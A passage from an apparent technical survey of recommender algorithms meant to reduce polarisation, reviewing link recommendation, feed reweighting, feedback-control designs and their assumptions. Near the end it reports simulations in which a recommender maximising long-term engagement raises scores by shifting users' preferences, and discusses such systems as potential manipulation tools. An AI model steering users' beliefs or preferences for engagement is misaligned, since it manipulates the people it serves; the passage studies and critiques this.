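This favours moderates. In the earlier example with five users, the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted that a tie to the opponent would reduce polarisation by 0.429 and a tie to the moderate would reduce it by 0.094. The moderate is therefore the better suggestion if the user is at least 4.6 times as likely to accept it.

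### Choosing several ties together

How much a tie lowers conflict can depend on which other ties users accept. Suppose A has an innate opinion of 1, B and C have innate opinions of 0, and nobody is connected. A tie between B and C would change nothing because they agree. But if A and B connect first, B's expressed opinion rises to 1/3, and a tie between B and C then lowers conflict by 1/24.

In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021) looked for the k new ties that would together lower conflict the most. There are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 ties from 10,000 candidates, so checking every combination is impossible. Their greedy algorithm instead uses the tie-addition formula to add the best single tie at each step, as does Sun and colleagues' later method.

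If the benefit of each tie could only shrink as others were added, a standard theorem would guarantee at least 63% of the best possible reduction. The example with A, B and C breaks that condition. Zhu and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee that depends on the network:

share of the best reduction ≥ (1 − e^(−αγ)) / α

Here γ measures how close the problem comes to having diminishing returns, and α measures how much a tie's benefit can shrink as others are added. Both lie between 0 and 1. The paper calls this a constant-factor guarantee, but its bounds on γ and α guarantee almost nothing for a social network with very popular accounts. If one user has 1,000 ties and another has only one, they guarantee less than a hundred-thousandth of the best reduction.

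In practice the algorithm did much better. On four networks with 34 to 516 users, Zhu and colleagues found the best set of up to eight ties by checking every combination of 30 candidates, and the greedy choices were almost as good. They also built a faster version that estimates the formula with random projections, which compress long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. For 50 ties, it achieved 98.8% to 99.9% of the exact version's reduction on networks of up to about 24,000 users. It took just under two hours on a YouTube network of 1.1 million users.

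These tests used randomly generated opinions and assumed that users accepted every suggested tie. If users accepted one suggestion in twenty, 50 suggestions would produce two or three ties. The algorithm could multiply each predicted fall in polarisation by the chance of acceptance, but it would still choose later ties as if users had accepted all the earlier ones.

### Learning to look outside the echo chamber

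FRediECH, a friend recommender by Tommasel and colleagues, uses a neural network to learn which users have similar patterns of interaction. The network's training gives more weight to interactions between users whose patterns differ. FRediECH doesn't use an opinion model or predict a change in polarisation.

The data came from 6,442 Twitter users who had discussed Obamacare and about 7 million of their tweets. The model used three networks, which recorded how often each user mentioned, replied to and retweeted each of the others. The researchers also used BERT, a 2018 language model, to convert each user's last 15 tweets into numerical representations, and averaged these. The model combined this average with an embedding it learned during training.

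For each type of interaction, FRediECH uses a graph convolutional network to describe the person receiving the suggestion and, separately, the candidate. The network mixes the numbers representing a user with those of the accounts they interact with. FRediECH then joins the two descriptions and passes them through two further layers. A shorter path combines the two users' embeddings directly. FRediECH adds the outputs of the two paths to get Ŷ, the predicted strength of the users' interaction, and suggests the candidates with the highest values.

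Training reduces the loss

L = (1/|E|) Σ d(i, j)^β · (Ŷᵢⱼ − log₂(2Yᵢⱼ))²

where Yᵢⱼ is the number of recorded interactions, |E| is the number of connected pairs and d is a distance between 0.1 and 0.9. The distance comes from a separate embedding, trained beforehand, that places users with similar interactions close together. The researchers set β to 1. The same prediction error therefore counts nine times as much for the most distant pair as for the closest. They also added random pairs with a target of 0 and a weight of 1 − d, so that the model would not learn to reject every distant stranger.

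Tommasel and colleagues trained FRediECH on interactions before 30 August 2017, about 80% of the total, and tested it on later ones. It suggested ten accounts to each user. Precision is the share of suggested accounts that the user later interacted with, and recall is the share of the user's later contacts that were among the suggestions. The ranking score, nDCG, is higher when correct suggestions are nearer the top of the list. Diversity and novelty both compare the communities that accounts interact with. Diversity measures how much the suggested accounts differ from one another, and novelty measures how much they differ from the user's existing contacts.

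| Method | Precision | Recall | nDCG | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRediECH | 0.152 | 0.183 | 0.685 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.632 | 0.359 | 0.431 |
| Most popular accounts | 0.281 | 0.220 | 0.686 | 0.369 | 0.559 |
| GraphRec (a graph neural network) | 0.103 | 0.183 | 0.389 | 0.935 | 0.842 |
| Random accounts | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.459 | 0.732 | 0.699 |

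FRediECH's precision was only a little more than half of Adamic–Adar's, although the paper's abstract reports better relevance than the alternatives. But FRediECH ranked its correct suggestions well, and its novelty was more than twice Adamic–Adar's. Removing the random pairs from training lowered novelty to 0.82, so those pairs account for part of the gain in novelty.

The novelty score covers all ten suggestions, of which only about 1.5 were correct on average, so it doesn't show whether the correct ones came from outside the user's usual circle. Accounts from another community may also share the user's politics. Because replies and mentions count as interactions, a "correct" suggestion could be someone the user later argued with.

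### Whether relevant suggestions also reduce conflict

Wang and Kleinberg tested directly how closely relevance and conflict reduction are related. They compared 13 methods on the Reddit and Twitter networks from the earlier work on redesigning whole networks. Seven used simple network measures such as the Jaccard index and personalised PageRank, and five learned from the data. The last chose ties to minimise conflict, without considering whether users would accept them.

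In each test, the researchers hid 100 existing ties and mixed them with between 100 and 1,000 random pairs of unconnected users. Each method divided a total tie strength of 100 among these candidates. Only the hidden ties counted as acceptable, so any strength a method gave to the other pairs had no effect. Wang and Kleinberg scored the result by its conflict awareness:

conflict awareness = fall in conflict achieved / largest possible fall with the same total tie strength

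The highest score highlighted was 0.95, for a graph neural network called R-GCN on Reddit. This was in the easiest setting, which had as many hidden ties as random pairs, so random guessing would have put half of the strength on acceptable ties. The Jaccard index mostly scored below 0.2 on Reddit. Most methods did worse as the number of random pairs grew, though the graph neural networks' scores fell somewhat less.

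The pure conflict minimiser had the worst recall on both networks but usually the highest conflict awareness. It found few acceptable ties, but they joined people with very different opinions. The fall in conflict depends on the square of the opinion gap, so one tie across a gap of 1 can reduce conflict about as much as 25 ties across gaps of 0.2. The more accurate methods mostly found ties with smaller effects, but wasted less strength on pairs who would not connect.

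Relevance and conflict reduction are therefore compatible, but one doesn't guarantee the other. Some of the more accurate methods reduced conflict better and others did not. Wang and Kleinberg suggest combining the two aims in future work, and Garimella and colleagues' multiplication is a simple way to do it.

The test may make ordinary recommenders look safer than they are. Users had already formed the hidden ties themselves, so the results provide little evidence about introductions to people they would not have found on their own. The test also added ties without removing any, so even the worst method could do no harm under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The results could differ if users drop an old follow for each new one, as in Cinus and colleagues' simulations. A platform could find out which assumption fits its users better by recording whom they unfollow or stop reading after they accept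 a suggestion.

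## Changing how often each followed account appears in a feed

A feed recommender can act immediately because it controls how often each followed account appears, whereas a people recommender has no effect until someone accepts a suggestion. In opinion models, the tie strength aᵢⱼ represents the attention user i gives to user j, so showing i more of j's posts raises aᵢⱼ. Researchers have studied such changes as both a cause of polarisation and a remedy for it.

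### Why a platform that avoids disagreement can polarise its users

Chitra and Musco modelled a platform that tries to minimise disagreement, D, because it expects people to engage more with posts they agree with. In each round, opinions settle as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and the platform then changes the tie strengths to reduce D while treating those opinions as fixed.

Two limits keep the changes realistic. Each user's total tie strength stays the same, since otherwise the platform could bring D to zero by deleting every tie. The new strengths W must also stay close to the original strengths W₀:

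‖W − W₀‖ ≤ ε‖W₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every user has 100 equal ties and ε = 0.5, the platform can drop 20 of each user's ties and spread their strength over the other 80.

Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design*, use a two-person example to show how weakening a tie can increase disagreement. The two people's innate opinions are 1 and 0, and a tie of strength 1 brings their expressed opinions to 2/3 and 1/3. Disagreement, D, is the tie strength times the squared gap between their expressed opinions, which gives 0.111. The platform weakens the tie to 0.8, expecting D to fall to 0.089. But the two people now influence each other less, so the gap widens from 0.333 to 0.385. D rises to 0.118, and polarisation, P, rises from 0.056 to 0.074.

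The conservation law for conflict explains why this keeps happening. Chitra and Musco point out that the platform and its users both minimise U, the total that Wang and Kleinberg call unhappiness. The platform's changes lower U, users lower it again when they adjust their opinions, and conflict rises by as much as U falls. With mutual ties, a platform that follows this procedure can therefore never reduce conflict.

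Chitra and Musco tested the procedure on the Reddit and Twitter networks that Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis had redesigned. With ε = 0.5, polarisation rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement, which the platform was trying to reduce, also rose whenever ε was below 0.7.

These multiples are so large partly because the networks started close to agreement. P cannot exceed 556 for the 556 Reddit users on a scale from −1 to 1, so a 700-fold rise is possible only if P started below 0.8. Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus" and analyse it with two equal camps whose innate opinions are 1 and −1. If N is the total number of users and each has c ties to the other camp on average, then

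P ≈ N / (1 + 2c)²

The number of ties within each camp does not matter. If 20 of each user's 100 ties lead to the other camp, everyone expresses an opinion of 1/41 or −1/41. Dropping those 20 ties returns everyone to 1 or −1, and P rises 1,681-fold.

This near-agreement comes from giving a person's innate opinion the same weight as a single tie, which is less than 1% of the total for someone with 100 ties. If the innate opinion instead counts for half and all the ties together for the other half, cutting off the other camp raises P by a factor of only 1.96. P rises in both versions, but the size of the increase depends mostly on an assumption about how stubborn people are.

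As a remedy, Chitra and Musco added a penalty to the platform's objective, so that it minimises

D + γ‖W‖²

Since each user's total is fixed, ‖W‖² is smallest when attention is spread evenly. The penalty therefore discourages large changes to a few ties. With γ = 0.2, polarisation rose by at most 4% on either network, and disagreement by at most 5%.

The penalty seems to work by giving the platform little reason to filter. In the example with two camps, dropping the 20 ties would add 5 to the penalty for each user and lower disagreement by only about 0.02. Disagreement hardly changes with the penalty, so Chitra and Musco present the remedy as having almost no downside for the platform, but the platform wanted disagreement to fall.

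### Rebalancing the accounts a user already follows

In *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement*, Federico Cinus, Aristides Gionis and Francesco Bonchi use the same control to reduce conflict. Their network is directed, which suits X and other platforms where follows are one-way. Here aᵢⱼ is the share of user i's attention that goes to account j, and each user's shares add up to 1. The update rule becomes

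new zᵢ = ½(sᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ)

so opinions settle at z = (2I − A)⁻¹s, where A is the table of shares. The algorithm may not add follows, and each user's shares must still add up to 1. Within those limits, it looks for the shares that minimise

f(A) = Σᵢ zᵢ² + ½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

The first term of f is meant to be polarisation, P, and the second is disagreement, halved so that a mutual follow does not count double. The paper assumes that the average expressed opinion is zero if the average innate opinion is zero, which is true for mutual ties but not for one-way follows. In a network with one-way follows, the first term equals P plus n times the squared average opinion, where n is the number of users. The algorithm can therefore lower f by moving the whole population towards the middle of the scale, even if people end up no closer to one another. For example, if the most popular accounts lean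 left, it may show less of them to everybody. A platform that wanted to avoid steering public opinion in this way would have to subtract the average opinion from each user's opinion before computing the first term.

The algorithm uses projected gradient descent, which repeats a small improvement followed by a correction:

1. Calculate the opinions that the current shares would produce.
2. For every follow, calculate how much f would change if its share rose slightly.
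3. Raise the shares that lower f and reduce those that raise it.
4. Set negative shares to zero, and divide each user's shares by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. If the platform wants a smaller intervention, mix the new shares with the original ones.
6. Repeat until f stops falling by more than a small amount.

Each round solves three systems of linear equations and takes time roughly proportional to the number of follows. Fewer than ten rounds are usually enough. But because f is not convex, the algorithm may settle on shares that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

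The tests included two real Twitter debates, one about Brexit and one about vaccination in Italy. A text classifier estimated users' opinions from their tweets. Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi compared their algorithm with three simple rules, which respectively favour accounts with neutral views, accounts whose views are far from the user's, and popular accounts. The table gives the change in conflict, measured by f, compared with leaving the shares unchanged.

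| Method | Brexit (7,281 users) | Vaccination (10,829 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing algorithm | −28.2% | −29.8% |
| Favour neutral accounts | −19.4% | −23.2% |
| Favour opposed accounts | −20.5% | +3.7% |
| Favour popular accounts | +1.6% | +0.4% |

Favouring neutral accounts gives more than two-thirds of the benefit without any optimisation. Favouring opposed accounts is less reliable. In an echo chamber, the followed account furthest from a moderate's opinion may be an extremist on the moderate's own side, which could be why the rule backfired in the vaccination debate.

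The paper also reports reductions of about 80%, but these compare the final conflict with the conflict among innate opinions. In the Brexit debate, ordinary influence between users would have removed about 75% of that conflict with no change to the feed, so only the 28% figure measures what rebalancing adds.

The algorithm took about 40 seconds on the Brexit network. It took between 56 and 79 minutes on a Flickr network with 2.1 million users and 31 million follows, for which the researchers generated the opinions.

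Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi also compared the rebalancing algorithm with an exact method on six small networks with mutual ties. The exact method finds the best weights if both people in a pair must give each other equal attention. Rebalancing allows unequal attention and usually did better, but the exact method did slightly better on two networks with evenly spread opinions. Rebalancing also allows the exact method's solutions, so in those cases the algorithm had not found the best weights available.

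A user can still follow an account whose posts no longer appear in their feed. In the chain of four users, if users 2 and 3 each divide their attention equally between their friend and their opponent, conflict is 2.52 in this version of the model. It falls to 2.04 if the opponent's share rises to 75%, and to 1.67 if the opponent fills the whole feed. User 2 would then still follow user 1 but never see their posts. Step 5 prevents this by keeping part of each account's original share. In the paper's tests on polarised, segregated networks, the algorithm still beat the simple rules when it changed 75% of the weights, although that is a large intervention.

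### Differentiating through the settled opinions

Kühne and colleagues generalised the approach with an algorithm called BeeRS ("Best Intervention for Recommender Systems"). It accepts any index that changes smoothly with opinions and weights, and any convex set of limits on the weights. For instance, a platform could require that a close friend's weight never falls below a certain level.

The task is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. At the upper level, the platform chooses weights w to minimise an index φ(w, z). At the lower level, users' opinions z settle at the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium for those weights, (I + L)z = s. The platform needs the hypergradient, which is the slope of φ with respect to each weight after opinions have adjusted.

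A direct calculation would first work out how every opinion responds to every weight. That requires one system of linear equations per weight, or 305,256 systems for the Reddit network if any pair of users can gain or lose weight. BeeRS instead solves a single system for a list of numbers v:

(I + L)ᵀv = ∂φ/∂z

Each vᵢ is the amount by which φ would rise, per unit, if user i's innate opinion rose slightly. The slope for the weight that user i gives to user j is then

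∂φ/∂wᵢⱼ + vᵢ(zⱼ − zᵢ)

The first term is the direct effect of the new weight on the index. The second is the indirect effect of pulling user i's opinion towards user j's. For the two people with innate opinions of 1 and 0, strengthening their tie has a direct effect of 1/9, because their disagreement gets more weight, and an indirect effect of −4/27, because their opinions move closer. The total is −1/27, so BeeRS strengthens the tie. Chitra and Musco's platform uses only the direct effect, so it weakens the tie.

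Kühne and colleagues ran both methods on the Reddit network with ε = 0.2, and both were trying to minimise disagreement.

| Method | Polarisation | Disagreement | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat opinions as fixed | +128.7% | +41.4% | 35.9 s |
| Treat opinions as fixed, with the penalty | −0.7% | +0.3% | 27.3 s |
| BeeRS | −40.2% | −21.5% | 82.9 s |

BeeRS mainly strengthened ties between people on opposite sides of the average opinion and weakened ties between people on the same side. The method that treated opinions as fixed did the reverse. Both methods could give weight to pairs with no existing tie, so this test was less restrictive than one that only rebalances the accounts a user already follows.

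Minimising disagreement can increase polarisation even when the recommender predicts how opinions will change. If the tie between the two people starts at 0.3 instead of 1, weakening it to 0.24 lowers disagreement from 0.117 to 0.110 after their opinions have adjusted, but raises polarisation from 0.195 to 0.228. When two people barely influence each other, the easiest way to reduce their disagreement is to separate them completely. A platform using BeeRS would do better to minimise polarisation or conflict.

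In the preprint's largest test, Kühne and colleagues treated about 3.1 million scientific articles as users and their 25 million citations as follower links. They randomly gave each user an innate opinion of −1 or 1, then added a neutral news agency and used BeeRS to set how much of its content appeared in each feed, with an average weight of at most 0.1 per user. Their index, the average squared opinion, fell by 38.6% in about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. This run had only one adjustable weight per user, and a citation network with random opinions gives little evidence of how people would respond to such an agency.

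On smaller versions of this problem, with up to 2,000 users, BeeRS was 10 to 1,000 times as fast as IPOPT, a general-purpose solver, and found slightly better solutions. The conference version, by Kühne, Grontas and colleagues (2025), reports results on problems with 4.8 million variables. BeeRS cannot be used to decide whether a tie should exist, because it works only with continuous weights.

### Turning weights into posts

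An optimal weight can be hard to turn into a feed, because feeds rank posts and an account that posts twice a month can't fill 10% of one. Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, argue that it is unclear how a timeline algorithm should use reweighted ties, and they change the mix of topics instead. If 30% of a user's recommended posts are about football, and one account writes 10% of the football posts that the platform recommends, that account supplies 3% of the user's recommendations. Repeating this multiplication for every user and account produces a second network, which they add to the network of follows.

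Their algorithm then adjusts how much of each topic a user sees to minimise conflict, for example by showing a little less of a divisive topic. Upper and lower bounds keep each topic near its original share, so the feed stays relevant. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can get as close to the true minimum as the designer wants, but this relies on assuming that writers are influenced by their audience as strongly as the audience is by them. Changing topics also gives less control over individual accounts, since a user who sees more football sees more of everyone who writes about it.

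### Errors in the opinions

All of these methods require everyone's innate opinion. Running the model backwards to estimate it magnifies errors badly for users with many ties, but much less if each user's ties have a total weight of 1. The innate opinion is then

sᵢ = 2zᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ

and an error of 0.05 in a user's expressed opinion becomes an error of only 0.1. However, this relies on every user giving exactly half of the weight to their innate opinion, which the rebalancing paper assumes without testing.

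Some classification errors would also make the feed narrow users' contacts instead of widening them. If a classifier mistakes a sarcastic government supporter for an opponent, the algorithm may show that account more often to other government supporters. Chandrasekaran et al. (2024), in *Recommender System Design via Online Feedback Optimization*, estimate opinions while the recommender runs instead of assuming they are already known.

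### Users and creators who respond

In the models, users keep following the same accounts when the platform changes how often each one appears. Real users can unfollow an account that starts to appear too often. In the four-user chain, raising the opponents' shares from 50% to 75% lowers conflict from 2.52 to 2.04, but if users 2 and 3 respond by unfollowing each other, conflict rises to 4. The change therefore lowers conflict on average only if the chance that they unfollow each other is below about 24%. Users can also keep following an account but scroll past its posts, in which case changing the feed doesn't change what they pay attention to.

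*Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks*, an economic analysis, suggests that such responses can change the conclusion. Curation raised polarisation when the network was fixed, but its effect was less clear once it could influence how many friends users followed and the quality of what people posted. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) includes another response, in which creators adapt their content to users' preferences to become more popular. If a feed started to favour neutral accounts, some partisan accounts might soften their posts, while others might only learn to look neutral. A model with fixed innate opinions cannot distinguish these outcomes, because it has no creators who choose what to post.

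### Constant weight and constant engagement

Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi's constraint preserves only the sum of the shares in a user's feed, which would be 1 for any feed. They write that it preserves each user's total engagement, but the number of reactions can still change. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day and reacts to 5% of posts from a friend and 1% of posts from an opponent. An even split produces three reactions a day. If the opponent's share rises to 75%, the user reacts to only two posts. If people often reply to opponents, the number of reactions could instead rise, and so could the hostility.

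The constraint protects readers but not the accounts they follow. When user 2's feed shows more of user 3, user 1's share of that feed falls by half. Across a whole network, a newspaper or campaign group could lose much of its audience because of where the algorithm places it on a scale of opinion.

A platform could add predicted engagement to the limits directly. If eᵢⱼ is the chance that user i reacts to a post from account j, it could require

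Σⱼ aᵢⱼeᵢⱼ ≥ (1 − τ) × the user's current value

where τ is the largest loss it will accept. This limit is linear in the weights, so BeeRS could handle it. In the example above, allowing a 10% loss would cap the opponent's share at 57.5%. If users 2 and 3 both reacted at these rates, conflict would fall by about 6%, compared with 19% when the opponent's share rises to 75%.

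## Recommenders that learn their effect while running

A platform that calculates feed weights in advance needs to know every user's opinion and ties, and it can't correct the weights if people react differently from the prediction. Feedback control corrects such errors while the system runs. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating, measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. It needs no information about how much heat escapes through the walls, and it still works after someone opens a window.

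A recommender can follow the same cycle as a thermostat. It shows some posts, observes how users react, estimates the effect on their opinions and adjusts the next posts. This suits a running platform, where users join, leave, change their minds and influence each other in conversations the platform can't observe. Unlike a thermostat, which measures temperature directly, a recommender has to infer opinions, mostly from clicks.

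### Estimating who influences whom

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender of this kind for a single topic. Each user i has an opinion zᵢ between −1 and 1. The recommender chooses a position pᵢ on the same scale, which is the stance of the articles it shows that user. It tries to minimise

−Σᵢ Pr(user i clicks) + γ Σᵢ eᵢ²

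where eᵢ is how far the user's opinion lies outside a moderate band, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in their simulations, and γ sets how much polarisation counts against clicks. This penalty measures how extreme people are, not how far apart they are. Two camps at 0.5 and −0.5 cost nothing, but a population that agrees on 0.9 is penalised.

The recommender also needs an estimate of how its choices affect opinions. The sensitivity Hᵢⱼ is the change in user i's settled opinion for each unit of change in the position shown to user j. If i and j are different people and Hᵢⱼ isn't zero, j influences i, either directly or through others. Estimating the matrix H therefore shows how influence spreads, even if the platform has no record of the ties between users.

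Suppose user 2 follows user 1. The recommender raises user 1's position from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two users' opinions rise by 0.04 and 0.02 respectively, both settling at 0.8. Dividing these increases by the 0.2 change in position gives sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.1. Both opinions are now 0.3 outside the band, so raising user 1's position further would increase the penalty at a rate of 2 × 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.18, before multiplying by γ. A recommender that ignored the network would count only the effect on user 1, which is 0.12.

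Clicks can instead push the recommender towards more extreme articles, because about half of the simulated users click with probability ½ + ½pz and so prefer extreme articles on their own side. If users 1 and 2 both behave this way and both see articles at 0.6, raising user 1's position adds expected clicks at a rate of 0.49. The recommender will therefore moderate user 1's articles only if γ is above about 2.7. At γ = 1, the value in the paper's main simulations, it would make them more extreme.

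The full procedure has a training phase and a cycle that repeats after launch:

1. Before launch, show users articles at random positions until their opinions settle, then ask them for their opinions. Train one neural network to estimate opinions from click rates and positions, and another to predict click rates from opinions and positions.
2. After launch, keep each user's position fixed for a while and count clicks.
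3. Use the first network to estimate everyone's settled opinion.
4. Compare the changes in opinions with the changes in positions since the last round, and update H.
5. Make small changes to the inputs of the second network to find how opinions and positions affect clicks.
6. Combine these results to find which direction lowers the total cost, move every position a small step that way, and return to step 2.

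Step 4 uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. It predicts how opinions should have changed, compares this prediction with the new estimates, and corrects H by more when the evidence is more reliable. If the recommender always moved everyone's position together, the filter couldn't identify whose articles had caused a change. The recommender therefore adds small random variations to the positions early in the run, which amounts to experimenting on its users.

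The design's training phase requires users to state their opinions, so the paper's description of it as relying solely on click data is true only after launch. In the simulation, the training phase collected 500 sets of answers, each covering every user.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that, on average, the positions come close to a point where no small change would lower the cost function. How close they come depends on the errors in the estimated opinions, click behaviour and sensitivities, and on the size of the random variations. Better solutions may exist further away. The proof assumes that opinions always settle at the same values for a given set of recommendations. The Friedkin–Johnsen model satisfies this assumption, but bounded confidence generally doesn't, because the final opinions can depend on people's initial opinions.

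The simulation had 15 users, whose opinions followed an extended Friedkin–Johnsen model. Over 50 runs, the network-aware recommender produced about 1.3% more engagement and a 9.3% lower polarisation cost than a version that treated users separately. Increasing γ reduced polarisation further with little loss of clicks, partly because half of the users clicked on anything close to their own opinion, including moderate articles. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss of clicks if everyone prefers extreme content.

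The method would be difficult to run on a large platform. For n users, H has n² entries, and each round provides only one change in opinion per user. Without information about the ties, the recommender therefore needs at least n rounds to work out all the sensitivities, which is 15 rounds in the simulation and a million for a platform with a million users. Each round must also last until opinions settle. The simulation ran for 416 rounds, which would take eight years if real opinions took a week to settle. A practical version would have to estimate sensitivities for groups of users, or use the follows that the platform already records.

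### Creators who move towards their audiences

In the model by Schüepp and colleagues, users' opinions depend on their initial opinions, their neighbours and the creators they see, while creators gradually move towards the average opinion of their own audience. A recommender that always picks the closest creator can trap users and creators. Schüepp and colleagues proved that if users have no social ties and creators never change, each user stays with one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's opinion.

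The proposed alternative recommends creators whose opinions are close to those of the user's wider social circle. For each user, the recommender averages the opinions of everyone who can influence that user within d steps in the network, including the user. It then randomly picks one of the five creators closest to that average, favouring the closest. If d = 0, the average is the user's own opinion.

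The choice of d matters most when communities are separate. In the forum with two camps of a hundred members each, at 1 and −1, suppose everyone is connected to everyone else in their own camp and ten pairs have ties across the divide. For a member at 1 with no such tie, one step reaches only the member's own camp, so the target is 1. Two steps also reach ten members of the other camp, which lowers the target to 0.82. Three steps reach the whole forum, and the target drops to 0.

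Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users with an average of 11 influencers each, 50 creators and two topics. They measured clustering with the silhouette score:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a user's average distance from others in the same opinion cluster, and b is the average distance from the nearest other cluster. If a = 0.2 and b = 1, the score is 0.8. Satisfaction was higher when the content a user saw was closer to the user's opinion.

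At d = 0, distinct clusters of users formed around creators. At d = 3, clustering fell sharply while satisfaction stayed high. At d = 6, clustering was also low, but users were much less satisfied. Giving users an average of 21 connections instead of 11 reduced clustering even at d = 0, so a denser network can provide some of the benefit without any change to the recommender.

The researchers also ran the method on a Facebook network of 4,039 people with about 45 ties each. The ties were real, but the researchers invented the opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same community. They compared only d = 0 and d = 3, and showed the results after 20 time steps, whereas the main simulation ran for up to 500. The test therefore doesn't show whether three steps would be a good choice for real opinions on that network. The recommender needs users' current opinions as input. It responds as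 those opinions change but, unlike the design by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, doesn't estimate how its recommendations changed them.

### Adding occasional variety

A platform could also interrupt the feedback loop by sometimes showing people something different. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, illustrate this with a model that has no social ties. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r pulls the user's opinion towards it:

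new z = (1 − α)z + αr

The recommender normally shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With probability ε, it instead shows content at a random point on the scale.

One group's opinions start between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.3 and 0.5. Without random recommendations, the groups drift to 1 and 0. If one recommendation in five is random (ε = 0.2), the average recommendation is 0.9 for users above the midpoint and 0.1 for those below it, so opinions settle around those values as long as users stay on their own side. The gap between the groups then grows from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of to 1, so the random recommendations reduce the loop's effect but don't prevent it.

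The model assumes that engagement is proportional to z · r. At ε = 0.2, long-run average engagement falls from 0.5 to 0.41. In simulations with 100 users over 30 time steps, De Pasquale and colleagues also found that more variety reduced both polarisation and engagement.

The engagement formula makes sense if z is interest in a subject, since someone with no interest won't click on anything about it. It makes less sense if z is a political opinion, because a user at 0 agrees completely with an article at 0, but the formula predicts no engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content that offends them. The model is useful for showing how the loop works, but a real platform shouldn't use its numbers to choose ε.

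### Predicting and penalising a shift in preferences

Adding random variety and learning by trial and error both affect users before the platform knows the result. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They were concerned that a system built to maximise long-term engagement could raise it by making users easier to please.

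Their method trains a neural network on past lists of recommendations and the items users chose from them. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and a fixed formula converts these into the chance that the user will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender, the platform generates a list with it, simulates the user's choice, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeats.

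The researchers then score each chosen item against the preferences the user has at that moment, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores. For example, if a recommender turned a jazz fan into a keen gambler, betting videos would score well on the user's current preferences but poorly on the other two.

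Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The table shows the scores when the system had access to the simulation's true rules for how preferences change.

| What the recommender maximises | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
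| Long-term engagement plus the two baseline scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. The researchers deliberately built the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this.

A real platform wouldn't know the true rules. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the learned model instead, it did almost as well. But the learned model overestimated the total score of the recommender that shifted preferences most, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised system higher, so it was good enough to choose between the two, but a platform that used it to approve any system scoring above 8 would have approved the harmful one.

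The method treats users separately, so it doesn't measure polarisation. A platform could extend it by simulating a whole network under the new recommender and under a baseline, and penalising any increase in polarisation over the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether a recommender appears harmful can depend on the baseline. Suppose polarisation is 100 today and would fall to 80 with a chronological feed or 90 with a new recommender. The recommender looks helpful compared with today but harmful compared with the chronological feed.

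Using people's initial preferences as the baseline makes every change suspect, including changes that come from learning something. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. Random recommendations allow people to change, but they aren't neutral either, because they reflect whatever creators happen to post. In the simulation, users' preferences drifted under random recommendations too.

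Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use as their baseline the opinions people would reach without recommendations, through their own beliefs and their neighbours' influence. This is close to what many people would mean by a recommender having no effect. But nobody can observe those opinions on a platform that has always used a recommender, so the baseline depends on a model of how opinions change.

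A chronological feed is practical because a platform can show it to some users and measure the result. Users influence each other, so it would be better to assign whole communities than scattered individuals. However, a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post constantly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define good behaviour for an AI system that can change what people want. Each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The right baseline therefore can't be determined by collecting better data, so it would be better for a platform to report its results against several baselines.

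### The objection that this is manipulation

A recommender has a lot in common with a propaganda system if it estimates people's political opinions, varies their feeds to find out what influences them, and picks posts for their effect on belief. Users didn't ask for this influence and would find it hard to notice. In the design by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whoever sets the moderate band decides which opinions count as moderate. If the band ran from 0.3 to 0.8, the same software would push the whole population towards one side of the debate. If γ were negative, it would reward extreme opinions.

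The design can also go wrong without any bad intentions. Mariano and Frasca's recommender rewards engagement and penalises polarisation, departures from the baseline, and strong recommendations. For one user with a baseline opinion of 0, and leaving out a further term for differences between neighbours' recommendations, the cost at any moment is

−w_E · z · p + (w_P + w_D) · z² + w_R · p²

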